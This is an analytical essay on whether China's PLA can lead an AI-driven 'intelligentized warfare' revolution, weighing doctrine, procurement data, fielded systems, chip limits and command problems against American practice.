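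Distrust could also make AI advice less reliable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A program trained on these filtered reports will produce the same slanted intelligence more quickly.

The PLA could be first to find the winning concepts even if some earlier steps in the argument fail. In his 2022 essay *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi notes that in 1940 France had many tanks that were better than Germany's. Germany had none in the 1920s, when it began to develop its ideas, because the Treaty of Versailles forbade them. An army can therefore lead a military revolution without leading in the technology. But it can hardly do so without the freedom to experiment and to report failure honestly, and the evidence for the PLA is weakest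 on this point.

Kania acknowledged that the PLA did not yet have a formal strategy for AI or an agreed set of ideas about AI in war, and that its writers showed "perhaps irrational enthusiasm". Four years later, Bassler and Noon found in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) that the PLA had still not adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. They quote a theorist who expected Star Wars to "become a reality". Lee reported in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023) that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, seemed to think the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI. But the PLA could still come first without a plan if its rivals lacked one too.

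### The Soviet comparison

Kania supports the argument with a Cold War precedent, when the Soviet Union had the concepts and the United States had the technology. She thinks China has the technological prerequisites and is also working on the concepts, so it could combine the two. She adds that PLA thinkers share the Soviets' holistic, dialectical style of thought, which Adamsky credited with much of the Soviet insight.

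The argument from style is no easier to check for China than it was for the Soviet Union. The two armed forces share Marxist training, but PLA academics also study Western theories of international relations, and PLA writers using the same dialectics have reached opposite conclusions about people and machines. The institutions offer a better parallel because the PLA, like the Soviet General Staff, treats military science as a discipline, has a large academy devoted to it, and holds that technology determines tactics. It has people whose job is to study how a new technology will affect war before anyone has used it in one.

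The comparison is weakest on who learned from whom. Soviet theorists drew their own conclusions from American weapons, whereas PLA writers started from American ideas about AI as well as American technology. They closely followed the Third Offset, the US defense innovation program announced in 2014 and centered on AI and autonomy. They also took the distinction between humans in and on the loop from American writing, and it appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once. Kania observes that the PLA seemed to have adapted its ideas about combining humans and machines mainly from US sources, without always defining them. Takagi judged in 2022 that "the United States is far ahead of China" in the military use of AI in general.

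Deep Green is the hardest case to reconcile with the comparison, because PLA researchers used an American design for supporting command decisions, one of the fields in which Kania expected the PLA to differ most from the United States. The Pentagon's DARPA ran the project in the mid-2000s to help commanders choose a plan during a battle. The software was meant to generate possible courses of action, predict how each would turn out and keep updating the forecast, so that the commander always had options ready before the enemy acted. Hu Xiaofeng and other PLA researchers studied the design closely and were working from it when it was about ten years old.

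A country can borrow ideas and still take the lead, as Germany did after its officers studied British experiments with tanks. Kania also had reason to think the Pentagon was neglecting the larger possibilities, since its main AI effort in 2017, Project Maven, began narrowly, with the analysis of drone video. But the Soviets got their head start because the Americans weren't paying attention. By 2017 the Americans were already theorizing about AI in war, which left much less for a rival to discover first.

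The Soviet case also shows that a head start in theory can be worth little to a country that cannot pay for the weapons. China's industry is far stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so if the PLA fails to carry out its own theory, the reason is more likely to be organizational. Kania warned of commanders who micromanage and services that use the word "intelligentization" to compete for money.

### A Chinese way of war

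In a 2021 journal article, Kania treated the PLA as a test case for theories of how armed forces innovate. If states copy the strongest power, as followers of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expect, the PLA should grow to resemble the US armed forces. If innovation depends on what an organization can afford and absorb, as Michael Horowitz argues, the PLA's budget and institutions matter more. Adamsky's work on culture suggests a distinctly Chinese approach. Kania expected the PLA's approach to differ from the American one because of its strategic culture, its organization and the wars it has to prepare for. The PLA's early borrowing fits the copying theory better, though an army may copy first and diverge later.

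By then the idea had entered official American assessments. The Pentagon's 2021 report to Congress on Chinese military power defined intelligentized warfare by the expanded use of AI and other advanced technologies "at every level of warfare". Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, objected that this definition left out the most distinctively Chinese part of the concept. In his reading, its core is the use of AI to control the enemy's will directly. This appeals to Beijing because invading Taiwan would bring very heavy losses, and China might not have to invade if it could break the will of leaders and voters in Taiwan and the United States.

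Takagi's main source is Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who proposed the idea of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. In one of Pang's scenarios, a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into the room of a president or senior commander and threatens the target or the target's family. Meanwhile, false news prepares the public to accept the resulting change of policy. Takagi adds that China already holds stolen data that could help it choose targets, including the confidential records of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

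Takagi warns against mistaking an officer's private book for Chinese policy, but he also says that Xi officially adopted Pang's theory. The evidence for that is thin, because the 2019 white paper uses the term without defining it and doesn't mention frightening presidents. He is more careful about whether the idea would work. In the 1920s the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet expected bombing to terrify citizens into demanding peace, but in Takagi's account no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone. He leaves open whether AI will change warfare as the tank did or fall short of its theorists' predictions as the bomber did.

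His own later research weakened the case. Of the *PLA Daily* articles he surveyed for 2023, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, of which 40 discussed decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, and only 14 operations in the cognitive domain. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, accordingly describes the boldest ideas, such as intimidating leaders, as "largely theoretical". He finds that PLA writers who discuss cognition mostly mean mass persuasion, and that China has advanced mainly in practical uses of AI.

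Other analysts still put cognition at the center. Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute told The Washington Times (2025) that cognitive warfare aims to change how people think, feel and act, rather than what they think. In his account, the PLA expects final victory to come from destroying an opponent's will to fight. Kania's *Minds at War* also examined China's pursuit of military advantage through cognitive science and biotechnology.

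In War on the Rocks in 2020, Michael Dahm described intelligentized warfare as mostly an extension of existing Chinese strategy, which AI might finally allow the PLA to carry out. This view fits the large share of PLA writing about processing information and deciding faster, as well as the older Chinese interest in blinding an enemy's networks. If Dahm is right, the PLA could become much more dangerous without leading a military revolution.

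## How far the concept reflects real capability

It is hard to tell whether AI is already making the PLA more dangerous, because most public evidence is indirect. Articles by officers and engineers show what they intend and where they disagree. Contracts show what the PLA wants and will pay for. Parades and exercises show that equipment exists, but not how well its software works. Only combat or realistic testing shows performance, and the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that most writing on military AI deals with what states hope to do rather than what they can do now. It argues that this is especially true of writing on the PLA, which keeps its technical abilities secret.

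### Doubts inside China

Chinese specialists have been more specific than the 2019 white paper about where the PLA lags. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Most of the specialists thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement.

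The complaints about data are the most specific. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy report that the armed forces still keep some data on paper and seldom digitize it, so nobody else can train software on it. Exercises are less intense than war, so a program trained on exercise data may behave differently in combat. Data from a real war would not fully solve this, because someone has to label each radar return as, for example, a destroyer or a decoy, and in battle it is often unclear which it was.

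Other writers worry about the connections between systems. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and long-range data links under water are difficult or impossible, which complicates the plan to hide machines on the seabed until someone activates them. Developers also lack common standards and work in what one article calls "scattered and chaotic conditions". Intelligentized warfare depends on joining every sensor to every weapon, so these problems matter more than a weakness in any single weapon. Testing is also a problem because a drone that works alone has to be tested again as part of a swarm, and no test can cover every situation.

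These articles have limits as evidence. Few of the authors would know about secret programs, and those who did could not write about them. Because open criticism can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, but an engineer may recommend better sensors as a routine part of the job. Some authors had something to gain, such as the vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance, who judged Chinese sensors well below the best foreign ones and wanted the state to fund companies in his field. Many of the search terms paired AI with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so they probably brought in more authors worried about escalation than a general search would have.

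In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) found the same pessimism in *PLA Daily* and other official media. The writers he cites all placed China well behind the United States in military AI and used American and Russian progress to argue that the PLA should hurry. An officer who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe the PLA as backward. But Bresnick notes that American officials report many of the same problems with trust, data and networks, so the complaints are better evidence that military AI is hard than that China is uniquely bad at it.

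### What the PLA buys

CSET has published three studies of the PLA's purchasing documents. The first used 343 notices of AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded between April and November 2020. The notices are available in CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. Bresnick's summary of CSET's earlier research lists the main uses as intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics and maintenance, and navigation and target recognition.

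McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA published 1,039 of them between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is less than 0.1 percent of China's military spending over the two years, but it does not measure the PLA's whole AI effort because the sample contains no classified contracts.

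Kania's 2017 argument depended on civilian companies passing their advances to the PLA, so the identity of the suppliers is more revealing than the sums. McFaul and his co-authors looked closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company that Kania cited, won 20, including one for a translation system and one for decision-support software. Military-civil fusion therefore does produce sales, but the large contracts still go to the old defense industry. State-owned companies received about $747,000 per contract on average, compared with about $170,000 for companies that report no state ownership. Some of the companies that report none almost certainly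 have state ties that they do not disclose.

For the third study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, turned from awards to requests for proposals, the documents in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. They drew on more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for, among other things:

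- software to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles
- programs that recognize submarines from sonar data, and others that combine satellite, radar and video images to track ships
- a system for making deepfakes, with a searchable library of faces, voices and scenes collected in at least ten languages
- tools that predict unrest and political tension from news and social media

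Much of this matches the theory in the articles, but with a narrower emphasis. Most of the targeting requests concern the first three of the six steps in American targeting doctrine, which are finding a target, fixing its position and tracking it. Few concern the strike, and none of the documents is for a major weapon system. This fits Dahm's view of intelligentized warfare as an extension of the older contest over information, but it may also reflect secrecy, since the PLA would probably not advertise publicly for an autonomous missile.

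Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision software as a way to make up for weak officers, but this idea does not appear in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's 52 articles. The requests that CSET quotes describe what the software should do but not which officers it should compensate for, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. CSET interprets this as a sign of experimentation and prototyping, and three months is too short to develop and properly test a wartime command system. The PLA may be learning quickly from cheap trials, or it may be paying for demonstrations that nobody uses. It is unclear which, because the documents don't show whether anything worked. Outsiders also can't easily check CSET's interpretation, since the requests are no longer online. CSET's "AI-related" category is broad enough to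 include cameras and fingerprint scanners at the gates of military bases.

### What the PLA has fielded

Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) was more cautious about the PLA's equipment than her earlier *Battlefield Singularity*. The PLA's own dictionary had defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition. It did have armed drones with limited autonomy, and it had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or partly on their own. She warned that nobody can tell from the outside whether a machine is autonomous or a person is steering it, and that China might deliberately exaggerate its capabilities.

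The best later source is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025. It describes "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept. Under a centralized command, a network of sensors and communications would find weak points in the American forces and direct attacks at them from every domain, with AI speeding up the analysis. This is recognizably a larger version of the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex. Some parts of the system exist. China had more than 359 surveillance satellites by January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and the PLA is investing in and fielding new satellite technologies, including automated detection and tracking.

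The table gives the strongest public evidence for several systems. "Requested" means only that the PLA asked companies for bids.

| System | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 armed drones | In service by 2020 | Kania |
| HN-1 underwater glider | Used in exercises in 2018 | Kania |
| JARI unmanned surface vessel | Advertised at a 2018 exhibition | Kania |
| Automated tracking by satellite | Entering service in 2024 | Department of War |
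| iFlytek Digital's decision-support software | Bought in 2023–2024 | McFaul and colleagues |
| Software to control 80 aircraft at once | Requested in 2023–2024 | Probasco and colleagues |
| DeepSeek language models | Requested in 2023–2024 | Probasco and colleagues |

At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that China has built these machines, at least as prototypes. The new generation of piloted fighters that could direct uncrewed aircraft is also unfinished. Two Chinese companies first flew prototypes in December 2024, and the Pentagon expects the fighters to be operational by 2035.

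Exercises are a harder test than parades, but they provide little evidence about AI. The PLA held large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. In assessing command and control in them, the Pentagon credits the PLA with coordinating better among its services and with the coast guard, which is an achievement of informatized warfare.

China's clearest use of AI against an opponent is in propaganda. The Pentagon judges that Spamouflage, a network of fake social media accounts, almost certainly used AI-generated material to undermine critics of China in Europe and to sow distrust between the United States and Japan. In August 2024 its accounts spread a deepfake video that appeared to show the president of the Philippines taking drugs. But the network is linked to China's Ministry of Public Security, not to the PLA. American intelligence agencies reported only that the PLA "likely planned"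 to use language models for fake news and false identities, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*.

### Models and chips

Chinese AI has improved a great deal since the doubters in Bresnick's sample wrote. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. By late 2026 the strongest American models were still a few months ahead, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. The PLA can install such a model on its own closed network and adapt it. Being a few months behind matters little to the PLA because it takes years to bring new equipment into service.

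Chips are a more serious constraint. American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced processors, and Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that Beijing still depends on foreign chips for high-end work. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon believed smugglers had probably supplied American chips to DeepSeek and Huawei for projects with possible military importance. The PLA has requested Nvidia and AMD chips, which shows that it prefers them but not that it would fail without them.

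Much military AI also does not need the most advanced chips. Training a leading language model takes many thousands of processors, but a program that picks out ships in satellite photographs is far smaller, and the computer inside a missile has to be smaller still. The chip shortage matters most for the more ambitious ideas, such as simulations of a whole war or a system that learns and adapts largely by itself. CSET also suggests that the PLA may put AI to use sooner even if American companies keep the best models.

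### Experience and command

The lack of combat data is harder to fix than the lack of chips. Chinese authors propose simulations, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial data companies. The PLA also trains against "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment and tactics, and it has studied the war in Ukraine closely. These are useful substitutes, but a simulated enemy behaves only as its designers expect. The problem is smaller for sensors than for command decisions, because Chinese patrols can record signals from American ships and aircraft near China in peacetime but cannot observe how an American commander would react to losing an aircraft carrier.

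Analysts disagree about whether centralized command makes this worse. Bresnick thinks it may keep the PLA from using decision software well, since advice is of little use to an officer who has no authority to act on it. Dahm thinks it is a mistake to see the PLA as rigid and Soviet-style. He says it tries to build command decisions into its plans beforehand, so that units and machines can keep operating if they lose contact with headquarters. This approach would suit autonomous weapons well as long as the war followed the plan.

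The PLA's record of revising its plans is not encouraging. It issued a new generation of operational doctrine in 1999 and did not issue the next until November 2020, and its leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn. As part of the reforms that began in 2015, it formed the Strategic Support Force to run information warfare, then dissolved it in April 2024 and divided its work among three smaller forces. The change may correct a mistake, but it also temporarily disrupts the people who run the networks that military AI depends on.

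The purges have reached officials who matter for technology. Li Shangfu lost his post as defense minister in October 2023, probably because of corruption in his earlier job as head of weapons procurement. He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had disappeared from important meetings by early 2025, before the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in 2026. Erickson (2025) notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon also listed previously unreported removals. Corruption in procurement casts doubt on whether equipment performs as its makers claim, and fear of investigation gives officers a reason to hide failed tests.

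Removing corrupt procurement officials may leave an armed force with better weapons. An analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer thought the overhaul of the Rocket Force after its 2023 scandal could mean China was putting internal reform and long-term growth first. That may be right, but the benefit would take years to appear, and the military loses experienced commanders immediately.

### Program, aspiration or slogan

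Some analysts treat intelligentized warfare as a guide to real programs. CSET's researchers conclude that Beijing is "backing up its words with concrete steps", and their documents support this for sensors, data and decision software. The Pentagon's account of multi-domain precision warfare supports the same conclusion, because it connects the idea to doctrine and war games, not only to newspaper articles.

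Others think the PLA's ambitions exceed its abilities. Lee described the PLA in 2023 as still grappling with institutional reform. In a 2026 RAND paper, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues identify integration as the key to the PLA's goals, and the writers Bresnick reviewed found the PLA weak at integration. This view is more convincing for autonomous combat and command by machine. It is compatible with CSET's view, since a government can spend money on capabilities it does not yet have.

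The more cynical view is that services and companies use the word to win funds, a danger Kania raised in 2017. Companies certainly have an incentive to call their products intelligent. According to McFaul and colleagues, even a small public contract can lead to subsidies, a better reputation and secret contracts with higher profits. But nobody has measured how much of the spending is relabeling, and the theory does not explain detailed requests about sonar or satellite orbits well, because there the PLA plainly has a problem it wants to solve.

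### Measured against American practice

It is fairer to compare the PLA with the US military than with the fully intelligent force described in Chinese theory. The US military has the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to support military decisions, and in December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial language models. The portal's first reviews were mixed. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). No comparable figure for the PLA is public. Most of this use is probably office work, such as drafting memos, which is not intelligentized warfare.

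Spending figures are a poor basis for comparing the two militaries. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, well over a hundred times the PLA total that CSET found. But the American figure is the most the contracts could pay, while the Chinese one covers only the awards the PLA chose to publish.

The two countries differ more clearly in operational use. American forces have reportedly used AI in the air campaign against Iran, while the PLA has no comparable wartime experience. But Iran could not attack American networks as China might, so the campaign is weak evidence of how the same software would perform while an equal opponent jammed its links, destroyed its satellites and fed it false data.
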